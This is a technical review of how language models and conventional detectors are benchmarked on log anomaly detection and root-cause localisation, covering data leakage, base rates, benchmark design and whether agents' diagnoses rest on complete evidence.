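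| Detector | Labelled faults in training | HDFS, random | BGL, chronological | Thunderbird, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | no | 0.908 | 0.285 | 0.033 |
| LogBERT | no | 0.758 | 0.283 | 0.039 |
| LogLLaMA | no | 0.968 | 0.326 | 0.127 |
| EagerLog | no | 0.931 | 0.639 | 0.457 |
| CNN | yes | 0.982 | 0.810 | 0.769 |
| NeuralLog | yes | 0.979 | 0.835 | 0.857 |
| LogCDM | yes | 0.984 | 0.870 | 0.850 |
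| LogLLM | yes | 0.997 | 0.916 | 0.966 |

DeepLog and LogBERT perform so poorly on the supercomputer logs because they identify an event only by its template's number, and many templates in the test data never occur in training. Guan and colleagues put the share at 41.1% for BGL and 83.3% for Thunderbird. Both detectors therefore treat each new template as a fault. When Guan and colleagues gave LogLLM template numbers instead of text, its average F1 over four logs fell from 0.959 to 0.591, so much of its advantage comes from the wording of the lines.

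LogLLaMA has the same weakness because it predicts template numbers, even though it is built on a large language model. Yang and Harris (2025) reported that it beat the best earlier detectors on all three logs. The much lower scores in the table come from the developers of a competing detector, who used the published code and settings without retuning them for the new split, which may account for some of the gap.

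The detectors trained on labelled faults also did much better than the others. Across the four logs, these six averaged between 0.771 and 0.959, and none of the rest averaged more than 0.687. On BGL, LogCDM's next-event model scored 0.390 after training on normal windows only, and 0.845 after training on labelled faults as well. Someone would have to find and label past faults before the shop's engineer could expect scores like those in the lower half of the table.

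Good detectors now score too close together on HDFS to be ranked. The CNN, NeuralLog, LogCDM and LogRobust (another small network) all score between 0.979 and 0.984, a narrower range than LogCDM's own five runs, which ranged from 0.981 to 0.988. LogCDM's drift statistic reaches 0.800 on HDFS with no trained model. Talukdar and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, which found that the commonly used logs contain many sessions that are trivial to separate.

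Researchers have known about most of these problems for years. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (Le and Zhang, 2022) re-examined five detectors on four public logs when most papers reported scores above 0.9 on HDFS. It found that the choice of training data, the grouping of lines into windows, the share of faults, and errors in the labels all had a large effect on the results, and it concluded that log-based anomaly detection remained unsolved. According to Talukdar and colleagues, LogRobust lost 37% of its score in that study when 1% of the labels were wrong. *Try with Simpler* (2023) did not shuffle sequences before splitting them, although it described shuffling as the widely used method at the time.

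Thunderbird has only 29 faulty windows, so one error can noticeably change a detector's score. LogLLM detected 28 of them and raised one false alarm, so its precision and recall are both 0.966. One more miss would have cut its recall to 0.931. LogCDM's F1 on Thunderbird is 0.850 ± 0.075, which is too uncertain to show whether it is better or worse than NeuralLog.

### Leaked sequences and balanced tests

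Test data can leak into training even when researchers know about the risk. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary first measured an F1 of 0.913 for DeepLog, then noticed that the normal sequences in the test had also been in the training data. With separate test sequences, DeepLog's F1 was 0.698, with a precision of 0.584 and a recall of 0.867.

Even an F1 of 0.698 is only slightly better than flagging every case. Half of the test cases were faulty, so a program that did this would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Patel and colleagues found that some language models flagged nearly everything. Mistral-Small, a model with 22 billion parameters, received five-line windows and an instruction but no examples. It called at least 98% of the windows anomalous on three of the four logs. It was right 50% to 51% of the time, no better than chance, yet its F1 was between 0.67 and 0.72.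 The researchers recommend reporting the share of cases a model flags alongside its F1, which would show when a model flags nearly everything.

Showing the model three similar past windows with their labels raised F1 considerably. With these examples, Mistral-Small and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on BGL and 0.88 or 0.89 on Thunderbird, compared with 0.51 to 0.73 on these logs without them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, flagged 92% of the BGL windows as anomalous without examples and 57% with them, and its F1 rose from 0.704 to 0.938. The retrieved text also raised its price from $0.94 to $2.15 per 1,000 windows.

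Some of the improvement may be another form of leakage. The search excluded the window under test, but Patel and colleagues caution that near-copies of it could remain in the store. Supercomputer logs often repeat the same error many times in a row, so a labelled near-copy could reveal the answer. This is less likely on HDFS, where no model scored above 0.687 with or without retrieval. However, the HDFS test was unfair to the models, since five consecutive lines often contain only part of a block's history.

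A balanced test set gives misleading results even when the detector is good and there is no data leakage. On a test set of 1,000 faulty and 1,000 normal windows, a detector that catches 95% of faulty windows and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal ones produces 950 correct alarms and 10 false ones. Its precision is 950/960, or 0.99, and its F1 is 0.97.

Now suppose the shop produces a million windows, of which 1,000 are faulty. The detector still catches 950 faults, but 1% of the 999,000 normal windows is 9,990. It raises 10,940 alarms and only 950 of them are real, so precision is 0.09 and F1 is 0.16. The detector has not changed at all. With recall r, a false-alarm rate f and a share p of faulty windows,

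precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

and when p is small, even a low f produces more false alarms than there are faults. For half the alarms to be real, the shop's detector could raise a false alarm on only about one normal window in 1,050. In one production setting that Wang and colleagues describe, clearing a single false alarm meant reviewing about 300 lines and took roughly 2.5 engineer-hours. At that rate, no one would work through 9,990 of them.

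The same arithmetic explains part of the table above. DeepLog's precision and recall imply that it raised a false alarm on roughly 47% of normal windows on BGL and about 8% on Thunderbird. Yet its F1 was 0.285 on BGL and only 0.033 on Thunderbird, because just 0.15% of Thunderbird's windows were faulty. F1 is therefore hard to interpret without the share of faults in the test set, and ranking logs by F1 can put them in the wrong order.

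### Language models as line-by-line classifiers

*LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (Patel, 2026) reports that GPT-4, with no fine-tuning or examples, reached an F1 of 0.81 to 0.88 on four public logs, while small fine-tuned models reached 0.93 to 0.99. These figures need caution because the paper describes no split between training and test data. For three of the logs, it uses windows of 20 lines that move forward one line at a time. Neighbouring windows therefore share 19 lines, and a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test data.

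Several details in the paper are also inconsistent. According to the text, GPT-4 without examples outperforms some traditional methods, but in the results table it scores below all of them on every log. The introduction reports gains of 8% to 12% from a new style of prompt, but the results show about three points. The paper gives 16,838 as the number of labelled HDFS blocks, but that is the number of anomalous blocks. At its stated price of $8.40 per 1,000 GPT-4 predictions, one pass over every Thunderbird window would cost about $1.8 million, so the tests must have used a sample, which the paper does not describe. Its ranking of fine-tuned models above prompted ones is still plausible. *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (Li, Wang and Lu, 2026), which used chronological data, found an average F1 of about 0.58 to 0.61 for plain prompts and about 0.99 for the best fine-tuned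 models.

Wang and colleagues ran a more careful test with newer models. They trained on the first 85% of the BGL lines and tested on the last 15%, which had 712,195 lines and 46,278 faults. Six commercial language models classified each line separately. The prompt contained 96 examples of faulty lines, including at least one from every template that had produced a fault in the earlier data.

The paper's own detector, FAME, uses a large language model only once, to sort the templates into kinds of failure such as memory errors and network faults. A small model then assigns each line to one of these groups, where another small model or a fixed rule classifies it as faulty or not. The simple baselines were a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and uses only the template's number, and a logistic regression on vectors that represent the line's meaning. The table's counts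 of false alarms and missed faults are calculated from the published precision and recall, and its prices from the published cost of one full pass.

| Detector on BGL | F1 | False alarms | Missed faults | Cost per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAME, best run | 0.982 | about 840 | about 860 | $0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.969 | about 2,940 | 2 at most | $4.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.960 | about 3,850 | 2 at most | $11.76 |
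| GPT-5-mini | 0.891 | about 11,330 | 2 at most | $1.18 |
| Logistic regression | 0.657 | about 44,700 | about 1,800 | not given |
| Random forest | 0.336 | about 10 | about 36,900 | not given |

The language models caught practically every fault. GPT-5.4's precision of 0.923 means that it flagged only about 7% of lines, although Wang and colleagues suggest that the models caught the faults by flagging most lines. The models did far better here than the models given no examples in the TriCalRAG tests, probably partly because the 96 examples showed them what this system's operators count as a fault. Some of the models may also have seen the labels in training, since BGL and its labels were public long before the models were trained.

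BGL changes so much over time that nearly 80% of the faulty lines in the test had templates that did not occur in the earlier data. The random forest caught 20.19% of the faults, exactly the share whose templates did occur there. On Thunderbird, every faulty test line had a template from the earlier data, and the random forest scored a perfect 1.00. A near-perfect score on that sample therefore does not show that a new detector is better than a random forest. GPT-5.4 also scored 1.00 there, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.915 and GPT-5-mini only 0.791.

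FAME's 1.2-point lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 on BGL is less certain than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues report the best of five runs for FAME, and its F1 had a standard deviation of up to about two points between runs at this amount of labelling. The score also depends on which language model groups the templates. The best result used groups from Claude Sonnet 4.6. With groups from three other language models, FAME scored 0.978, 0.941 and 0.926, and the last two are below Haiku's score from reading the lines directly.

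The choice also depends on how serious and how common faults are in the team's own system. If missing a fault would be very harmful, 2,940 false alarms may be acceptable in exchange for missing almost no faults. But the BGL test set has a high share of faulty lines, 6.5%. If only one line in 1,000 were faulty and each detector kept its error rates, FAME's precision would fall from 0.98 to about 0.44, and Haiku's from 0.94 to about 0.18.

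The direct approach costs too much to use at scale, at least in this form. The six models cost between 0.12 and 1.4 cents per line at list prices. For a service that writes 200 million lines an hour, the cheapest would cost about $235,000 an hour. Most of each 4,652-token prompt is the same instructions and examples, so sending many lines in one call would reduce the cost considerably. Storing the verdict for each template, the way parsers store templates, would also reduce it considerably, but a stored verdict would be wrong for some lines whenever normal and faulty lines share a template, which is common in BGL.

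FAME processed about 1.17 million lines an hour on a machine with four graphics processors that rents for $1.34 an hour. The same service would need around 170 such machines, costing roughly $230 an hour in total. Training and testing FAME on BGL cost $10.23, excluding the work of labelling the 53,287 lines it learned from, which would take about 148 hours at ten seconds a line.

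## Root-cause localisation tested on known failures

When an alarm goes off, the shop's engineer knows that checkouts are failing, but she still has to trace the failure to the connection limit in the payments service. To test whether a language model can do this, researchers need failures whose causes they already know. They usually create these failures by breaking a test system on purpose, which is called fault injection. They record the telemetry, give it to the model, and compare its answer with the fault they injected.

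Models are much worse at locating root causes than at parsing logs or flagging faulty lines. In the original paper on OpenRCA, a test built from 335 failures, the best model solved 11% of the cases. The highest later scores are around 40%.

### From telemetry to a diagnosis

The simplest approach uses a single prompt. Ordinary detectors reduce the telemetry to a list of alerts, and the model names a cause from that list. For the shop, the list might contain slow responses from payments and errors from orders and the gateway. It would probably leave out the settings line, which looks routine, so the model could only guess why payments had become slow.

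In *OpenRCA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested single prompts containing a sample of the raw telemetry instead of alerts. They kept one reading a minute and only 53 of the 1,263 kinds of metric, but the prompt was still about 100,000 tokens long.

An agent that writes code avoids the long prompt. In RCA-agent, which Xu and colleagues designed, one language model acts as a controller and decides what to look for, and another writes and runs Python programs to find it. The programs read the raw files and return only their results. When a program crashes, the model that wrote it reads the error message and tries again. For the shop, a program could list the log messages that occurred only once in the half-hour, including the settings line. The design depends on how well the model corrects its own mistakes. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best of six models with single prompts, but it did worst of the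 four that ran as agents because it rarely corrected code that had failed.

An agent with fixed tools can run only the queries its designers prepared, such as those that fetch a service's recent logs, settings or dependencies. However, researchers can see exactly which evidence it collected.

### Scoring a diagnosis

Exact match requires every part of the answer to be right. For the shop, the answer must include the payments service, the wrong connection limit, and a start time close to 10:02:11. An answer with the right service and time but a crash as the fault scores zero, the same as an answer that gives the gateway as the cause. Researchers often supply a list of possible components and fault types so that a correct answer in different words is not marked wrong. The list also makes guessing easier, and engineers do not have one in a real incident.

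Other tests score a ranked list of suspects. Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RCAEval*, compute, for each failure,

AC@k = (true causes among the first k suspects) / (the smaller of k and the number of true causes)

and average the result over all failures. If every failure has one cause, AC@k is the share of failures in which that cause is among the first k suspects. Suppose a method ranks the shop's suspects as database, payments, orders. AC@1 is 0 and AC@3 is 1. Avg@5, the mean of AC@1 to AC@5, is 0.8. A ranking is useful to an engineer who is willing to check several suspects. However, it often covers only the component, so a method can score well without any idea of what is wrong with it.

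### The OpenRCA benchmark

Xu and colleagues took their data from the AIOps Challenge, a yearly competition in automated IT operations. The failures come from a telecom database system, a bank and an online market. They drew a more balanced set of 412 from the 1,753 recorded failures. Three experienced engineers checked whether the telemetry pointed to the labelled cause and removed 77 records. That left 51 telecom failures, 136 from the bank and 148 from the market, with 68 GB of logs, metrics and traces.

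Each case is a question in plain English about a 30-minute window. The question gives the number of failures in the window and asks for the component, the fault type, the start time, or a combination of these. A case earns one point if every requested element is right and zero otherwise. A start time counts as right if it is within 60 seconds of the true one.

With single prompts, the models solved between 3% and 7% of the cases, even when engineers had picked out the most useful metrics for them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the study, solved 38 of the 335 cases (11.34%) when run as an agent. The published percentages imply that it solved 25 of the 149 questions with one element, 13 of the 143 with two, and none of the 43 with all three.

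Some of those points could be luck. The telecom data has only five fault types, so a blind guess is right one time in five. A rough calculation from the lengths of the answer lists suggests that guessing would get about 7% of the one-element questions right, compared with the agent's 17%.

Xu and colleagues describe in detail a case from the bank, between 23:00 and 23:30 on 6 March 2021. The agent had to name only the faulty component. It worked out a normal upper limit for each metric, listed the readings above it and discarded brief spikes, which left two database servers and an application server called Tomcat01 as suspects. It then extracted the traces that involved them and found that the most common chain of calls ended with Tomcat01 calling itself. In Tomcat01's logs it found unstable connections and failed memory allocations, and it attributed the failure to lost network packets.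 The labelled fault was network delay on Tomcat01. The agent scored the point because it named the right component, but an engineer who acted on the full diagnosis would have looked for the wrong network fault.

The agent checked metrics, then traces, then logs because its instructions set that order. By the time it opens a log, it usually has a suspected service and is looking for confirmation. If the metrics lead it to the wrong service, it will read that service's logs. The telecom data contains no logs. An OpenRCA score therefore measures how well a system analyses mixed telemetry, much of it numerical, not just how well it reads logs.

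### OpenRCA scores over time

The benchmark's own agent does better with newer models. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) ran the agent with GPT-5.2. It fully solved 29.4% of the telecom cases, 27.9% of the bank cases, and 11.4% and 16.7% of the cases in the market system's two deployments.

Gopal and Krishnan also give the published results of RCAFlow, a 2026 agent that follows workflows built from troubleshooting documents. The table shows the percentage of cases fully solved. The overall figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.2 are calculated from the results on the three data sets.

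| Agent | Model | Telecom | Bank | Market | All 335 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA's own | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | | | | 11.3 |
| OpenRCA's own | DeepSeek-V3 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| OpenRCA's own | GPT-5.2 | 29.4 | 27.9 | 14.2 | 22.1 |
| RCAFlow without its knowledge base | DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| RCAFlow | DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 38.8 |

On OpenRCA, RCAFlow with DeepSeek-V3 did far better than the benchmark's agent with the newer GPT-5.2. Most of this advantage came from RCAFlow's written troubleshooting knowledge, since its score fell by more than two-thirds without that knowledge. An OpenRCA score therefore measures the whole system, including the instructions, and is weak evidence of how good the model is by itself.

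This makes later entries hard to interpret. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, which collects scores on the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at 34.9%. That is three times the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but some of the gain could come from running the model in a different agent. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than these, so the best current system may well score higher.

Scores on different parts of OpenRCA are not comparable either. According to Gopal and Krishnan, the market system has 840 possible pairs of component and fault type (56 components and 15 fault types), while the bank has 112. Every system tested also receives the correct 30-minute window, so the tests do not cover finding when the trouble began in a day of telemetry.

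### Fault injection and the loudest service

OpenRCA grades the fault type and start time as well as the component. Most older tests grade only the component, and many use small demonstration applications. For RCAEval, Pham and colleagues injected faults into two web shops, Online Boutique and Sock Shop, and into Train Ticket, a booking system with 64 services. They ran each system normally under a random load, then broke one service and recorded what followed. They overloaded its processor or disk, leaked memory, delayed or dropped network packets, or planted bugs in the code, such as a missing parameter.

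The collection has 735 failures of 11 types. Because researchers injected the failures, they know what they broke and when, and do not have to reconstruct the cause from an engineer's report. Only 360 of the failures can be used to test a method that reads logs, because the other 375 have only metrics.

The methods supplied with RCAEval are conventional programs, not language models, and their results vary widely. For resource and network faults in Train Ticket, TraceRCA ranked the correct service first 66% of the time and MicroRank only 16%, although both use traces.

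Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, suspected that tests like these were too easy, so they wrote a deliberately crude rule, SimpleRCA, to check. It raises an alert when a metric goes above its usual range, a service responds much more slowly than normal, or a service logs many lines containing words such as ERROR or FAIL. It then names the service with the most alerts as the root cause.

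They compared the rule with published results for more complex methods on eleven public data sets, six of them from RCAEval. The rule ranked the right service first more often on seven of the eleven. The table shows six examples.

| Data set | Complex method | Right service first, complex method | Right service first, SimpleRCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCAEval, Train Ticket, resource and network faults | BARO | 0.67 | 0.80 |
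| RCAEval, Sock Shop, code faults | BARO | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Nezha, Train Ticket | Nezha | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Nezha, Online Boutique | Nezha | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Eadro, Train Ticket | Eadro | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| AIOps 2021 | ART | 0.72 | 0.63 |

BARO uses only metrics here, which probably explains why it scored zero on code faults, since bugs in code often show up in the logs. Fang and colleagues attribute much of Eadro's high score to similar patterns in its training and test data.

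The rule works because 68% of the 737 failures in these data sets produced strong symptoms only in the service that the researchers had broken. In 18%, no service showed strong symptoms, and in 14% another service showed stronger symptoms than the broken one. The shop's incident belongs to this last group. The payments service logs two warnings and no errors, while the orders service and the gateway each log an error, so a rule that counts error lines would pick one of those two.

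Fang and colleagues then built a harder benchmark on Train Ticket, with more varied requests, longer chains of calls between services and more kinds of fault. They made 9,152 fault injections and kept the 1,430 (16%) that users would have noticed through failed requests or long waits. Among the rest, some programs meant to overload a service were too weak to slow it down, others were so heavy that the operating system stopped them, and many code faults were in functions that no request called.

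On these 1,430 failures, eleven complex methods ranked the right service first 21% of the time on average. MicroRCA did best at 37%, and SimpleRCA reached 28%. But SimpleRCA ranked the right service in its top five 80% of the time, more often than any other method. Nearly all the methods failed on faults such as random errors in looking up network addresses or a server clock set to the wrong time.

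None of the eleven methods uses a large language model, but the result matters for tests of language models too. On the older data sets, a model could get a high score by naming the noisiest service, which an engineer can already find with a dashboard. Even a good score on demonstration web shops may not carry over to other systems. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) injected faults into servers that run a language model and tested 24 conventional methods on them. The methods that rely on traces largely failed, partly because a request to such a server does not leave the neat trail of calls that a request to a web shop does.

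### Failures that the data may not explain

Some wrong answers may be due to flaws in the test. If an injected fault left no mark on the telemetry, an agent could find it only by luck. *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis*, a critique by Traversal, which sells diagnosis software, gives an example from the bank. The labelled cause is high memory use on a database server, but the server's memory use stayed at about 98% before, during and after the labelled time. Such cases are plausible because Fang and colleagues found that many injected faults had no effect.

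Xu and colleagues had tried to prevent this. Their engineers removed failures whose telemetry was missing, did not reveal a cause, or pointed to a different cause from the label. Gopal and Krishnan later checked 70 cases from one of the market deployments. The labelled component had abnormal metric readings in 69 of them, and in 65 at least one of those readings fell within 60 seconds of the labelled start time.

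This evidence is weaker than it seems because Gopal and Krishnan knew which component to check, and they treat both counts as upper bounds. An agent receives abnormal readings from many components and has to choose among them, so an abnormal reading on the right component does not prove that the agent could have identified it.

They also found several features of the market data that make the cases harder. The median interval between injected faults was 26.6 minutes, shorter than the 30-minute window, so a window can still contain the effects of the previous fault. In 26 of the 70 cases, another labelled fault falls in the same window. In all 25 cases labelled with a whole service, the fault type describes a container (a packaged copy of a program that runs as part of a service), so the two parts of the label refer to different levels of the system.

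Still, agents miss many causes that the data does support. On the other market deployment, Gopal and Krishnan's own system solved 11 of 78 cases at first and 33 after they changed its instructions and added rules learned from other failures, with the same model and telemetry. At least 22 of the 67 cases it had missed were solvable, though the rest may not be. A firmer check is to have experts try to solve each case without seeing the label. OpenRCA's low scores would be easier to interpret if researchers also reported how many cases experts can solve under the same conditions.

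### Agents that query a system

In OpenRCA, the agent gets a folder of files, whereas an engineer in a real incident queries a running system and uses each result to decide what to check next. AIOpsLab and ITBench were early tests of this kind of work. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, describe both as live environments where researchers deploy an application, inject a fault and let the agent investigate.

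Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, worked with IBM on a version of IBM's ITBench for current models that covers keeping services running. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47%, GPT-5.5 scored 46% and Qwen3.7 Max scored 42%. Some models took nearly three times as many steps as others, but the longer investigations were not more accurate. In the OpenRCA tests, by contrast, agents generally did better when they took more than ten steps.

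Cloud-OpsBench has 754 cases and 57 fault types. Wang and colleagues injected the faults into Online Boutique and Train Ticket, which ran on Kubernetes, a system that starts, connects and restarts containers. The agent receives a description of the symptom, such as failing payments, and has twelve tools for reading logs, settings, alerts and source code. It must name the component and the fault type, but need not say when the fault started.

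The benchmark also measures the evidence that the agent collected. In one case, the currency service received no traffic. Its settings directed requests only to containers with the label "production", and the containers did not have that label. Wang and colleagues list four facts that an agent can establish:

- M1: no containers are receiving the service's traffic.
- M2: the service accepts only containers labelled "production".
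- M3: the running containers lack that label.
- M4: the application's settings file contains both the requirement and the containers' labels.

The evidence is complete if the agent has M1 and either M4 or both M2 and M3. A partial score averages the facts needed together and takes the higher score of two alternatives. An agent with only M1 and M2 scores (1 + 1/2)/2, or 0.75. Its answer may be right, but its evidence is incomplete because it never checked the containers.

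The table shows five of the eleven models tested, all of which ran in the same simple agent with at most 20 steps. The first two numeric columns give the share of cases with the right component and fault type, and the last two give the share with complete evidence.

| Model | Right answer, Online Boutique | Right answer, Train Ticket | Complete evidence, Online Boutique | Complete evidence, Train Ticket |
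|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

These scores are far higher than those on OpenRCA, probably for several reasons. Many of the Cloud-OpsBench faults are wrong settings that Kubernetes reports in plain words, and the agent does not have to write programs or find the fault's start time. Faults that leave no such message remain very hard to diagnose. On Train Ticket, GPT-5 solved 88% of the cases the researchers classed as easy and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. In the hard cases, the injected fault slows the network or overloads a processor, which delays many services even though every container can look healthy.

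GPT-5 gave the right answer on incomplete evidence in 33.1% of the Online Boutique cases, nearly half of its right answers on that system, and in 29.4% of the Train Ticket cases, more than two-fifths of its right answers there. It rarely gave a wrong answer on complete evidence, but the small model Qwen3-14B did so in 21.7% of the Online Boutique cases and 18.1% of the Train Ticket cases.

This measure could be unfair to an agent that finds a valid route the annotators missed. Wang and colleagues therefore read 100 randomly chosen correct answers with incomplete evidence, from three models. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message or event without tracing it to the setting or resource that caused it. In 22, the evidence still fitted more than one cause and the agent had guessed. Only five had reached the answer by a valid route missing from the annotations.

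Something similar to the 73 cases could happen in the shop. An agent could read "Waited 1900 ms for a database connection" and correctly answer that the connection limit is wrong without reading the settings line. But the same warning would appear if the limit were still fifty and a surge of customers had used up the connections, and then the answer would be wrong.

Adding worked examples from past cases to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 0.76 to 0.83 on Online Boutique but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.55 on Train Ticket. When Wang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the agent around it, accuracy stayed about the same, but the share of investigations with complete evidence and the number of tokens used varied considerably.

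### CTBench and the expert baseline

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on telephone and data networks with equipment from several makers. The agent types diagnostic commands, and the test system replays output recorded from real devices. Fifteen senior engineers wrote the tasks from past maintenance cases with the sensitive details removed. Other experts then solved each task without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any task on which the writer and the reviewer could not agree. Of 205 candidate diagnosis tasks, 126 remained. This review process guards against unsolvable cases better than the checks on OpenRCA.

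A correct answer names the device, the affected object (such as one of the device's interfaces) and the cause for every fault in the task. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, got 60 of the 126 tasks right, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code got 44. Five human experts, who split the tasks about evenly, got 102 right and needed 40 to 60 minutes per task. Their 81% success rate suggests that few of the agents' failures come from faulty tasks.

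Exact-match scoring understates how useful the agents would be to an engineer. The tasks contain 214 faults, and many tasks have more than one. In 28 tasks, someone had shut down a total of 60 network interfaces, and no agent scored above 11% on these tasks. An agent that finds two of three interfaces that were shut down has done much of the engineer's work but scores zero. Yan and colleagues also measured overlap, which is the number of items found in both the agent's answer and the true answer, divided by the number of different items in the two combined. GPT-5.5's average overlap was 75% for causes and 64% for locations, so it was better at recognising the kind of fault than at finding where it was.

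The tasks can be much easier when a single command reveals the fault. In 19 tasks, that command was unavailable, and agents had to infer the cause from indirect signs. GPT-5.5 solved seven of these, and 14 when Yan and colleagues made the direct evidence available. Sonnet 5.5 solved 14 in both cases.

Only 13 of GPT-5.5's 60 correct answers rested on all the evidence the experts had specified. This figure is harder to interpret than the one from Cloud-OpsBench because CTBench accepts only one set of commands for each task. The tasks were meant to rule out equivalent commands, but an agent that found a sound route the designers had missed would still lose credit. Each agent also tried each task only once, and the standard error on GPT-5.5's 47.6% score is 4.5 points.

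### Live testbeds and recorded data

On a live testbed, an agent can do much of what an engineer could, and the system responds. But the same injected fault can be mild in one run and severe in the next, because its effect depends on the load at that moment and on how the system recovers. If two agents face the fault in separate runs, one may score better because its run was easier. Repeating the runs gives a fairer average but takes a lot of work. Wang and colleagues point out that every run needs a clean deployment, a warm-up period, a check that the fault has taken hold, and a clean-up afterwards.

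They addressed this by running each fault once in a real cluster. After confirming its symptoms, they ran the twelve tools on everything an agent might query and stored the replies, about 600 for each Online Boutique case and 1,700 for each Train Ticket case. Every agent gets the same reply to the same query, so a difference in score comes from the agents, and researchers can test a new model without a cluster. The team rejected 46 of the 800 planned faults because they did not produce stable symptoms that an agent could diagnose.

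Recorded data limits what the agent can do. In Cloud-OpsBench, a query outside the stored set returns an error or an empty result, even if an engineer would have found it useful. Agents in CTBench cannot change a device's settings. The shop's engineer could test her diagnosis by raising the limit back to fifty and watching whether the checkouts recover, but an agent working from a recording cannot.

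## Examinations of the reasoning behind a diagnosis

The shop's engineer can test the agent's diagnosis by raising the connection limit, but that means changing a live system before she knows whether the diagnosis is right. Researchers who know the true cause can score the answer without looking at the reasons the agent gives, but until the engineer makes that change, those reasons are all she can check.

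Suppose three agents all answer "payments service". The first read the settings and saw that open connections were capped at five. The second chose payments because it logged the first warning, and the third because checkout failures usually start there. All three would be marked correct on a test that grades only the component, but only the first agent found what needs to be repaired.

If an agent names the right component three times out of four, an operator could act on its answers without examining its reasoning and accept the misses, as long as her incidents resemble the ones in the test. A score that rests on shortcuts may not carry over to her system. Picking the noisiest service, for example, worked on most of the older data sets but much less often on the harder Train Ticket benchmark.

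Coding agents have the same problem. *DataTrace* (2026) cites AgentLens, a study of coding agents whose patches had passed the tests. Depending on the model, 0.5% to 23.2% of these successful runs reached the patch through chaotic or unverified steps. Ranking the models by the quality of their process gave a different order from ranking them by pass rate.

### Tracing a fault forwards

An engineer works backwards from an alarm, and several causes can fit the same symptoms. Researchers who inject a fault know where and when it began, so they can work forwards from the broken service, checking which services it affected next until they reach the alarm. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this method, which they call PAVE, to label each step from cause to symptom in 500 failures. Several of them had also worked on the original OpenRCA or the Train Ticket benchmark.

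*OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1*, a published subset of the data, includes a failure in a hotel booking application that the researchers caused by overloading the search service's processor. The label identifies search as the root cause and records alarms on search and on the frontend, which receives customers' requests. Each case has telemetry from before and after the fault was injected, so a labeller can check that search slowed down once its processor was overloaded, and then that the frontend, which waits for search results, slowed down too.

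An agent that names the search service and explains that its overloaded processor delayed the frontend has given a grounded answer. Another agent might name the same service but claim that a fault in the frontend flooded it with requests, which reverses cause and effect. A test that grades only the component marks both answers correct.

Eleven models attempted the 500 failures. On average, they named exactly the right set of root-cause services in 20.7% of cases and at least one correct service in 76.0%. They connected a correct service to the symptom along a verified path in only 61.5% of cases, so about 19% of the answers that named a correct service lacked such a path. Exact matches were much rarer because an answer fails if it adds a wrong service or leaves out a true one. An engineer who received a list that included wrong services would still have to work out which services were at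 fault.

The labels also depend on rules. The account lincyaw published a 500-case version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and describes how a program generated the causal graphs. The team dropped some cases, including those with an empty or circular graph, and picked 500 of the remaining 705 for variety. The injection determines where the fault began, but the program's rules determine what counts as an effect. If the rules missed a real link, an agent that found it could lose credit.

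### Right answers with incomplete explanations

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored each agent's whole causal map, because the average of 61.5% does not measure how good the explanations were. They ran nine agents with the model Qwen 3.5 Plus on 500 failures from the Train Ticket benchmark, and repeated one of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for 5,000 runs in total. For each failure, they mapped how the fault spread, using the injection records, the telemetry and the application's known structure. At the end of each run, they prompted the agent to name the faulty service and draw its own map.

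They compared the services in the two maps, and then the links between them:

link F1 = 2 × (links in both maps) / (links in the agent's map + links in the true map)

In the shop, the fault spread from payments to orders and from orders to the gateway. Suppose an agent lists all three services but draws links from payments to the gateway and from orders to the gateway. Its F1 for services is 1.0, but only one of its two links is right, so its F1 for links is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2), or 0.5.

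The table shows five of the ten combinations. The last two columns cover only the runs in which the agent named the right service. mABC and OpenRCA's own agent were designed for fault diagnosis, while Claude Code is a coding agent and ThinkDepth.ai is a general research agent.

| Agent | Model | Right service | Service F1 when right | Link F1 when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mABC | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
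| OpenRCA's own | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Claude Code | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

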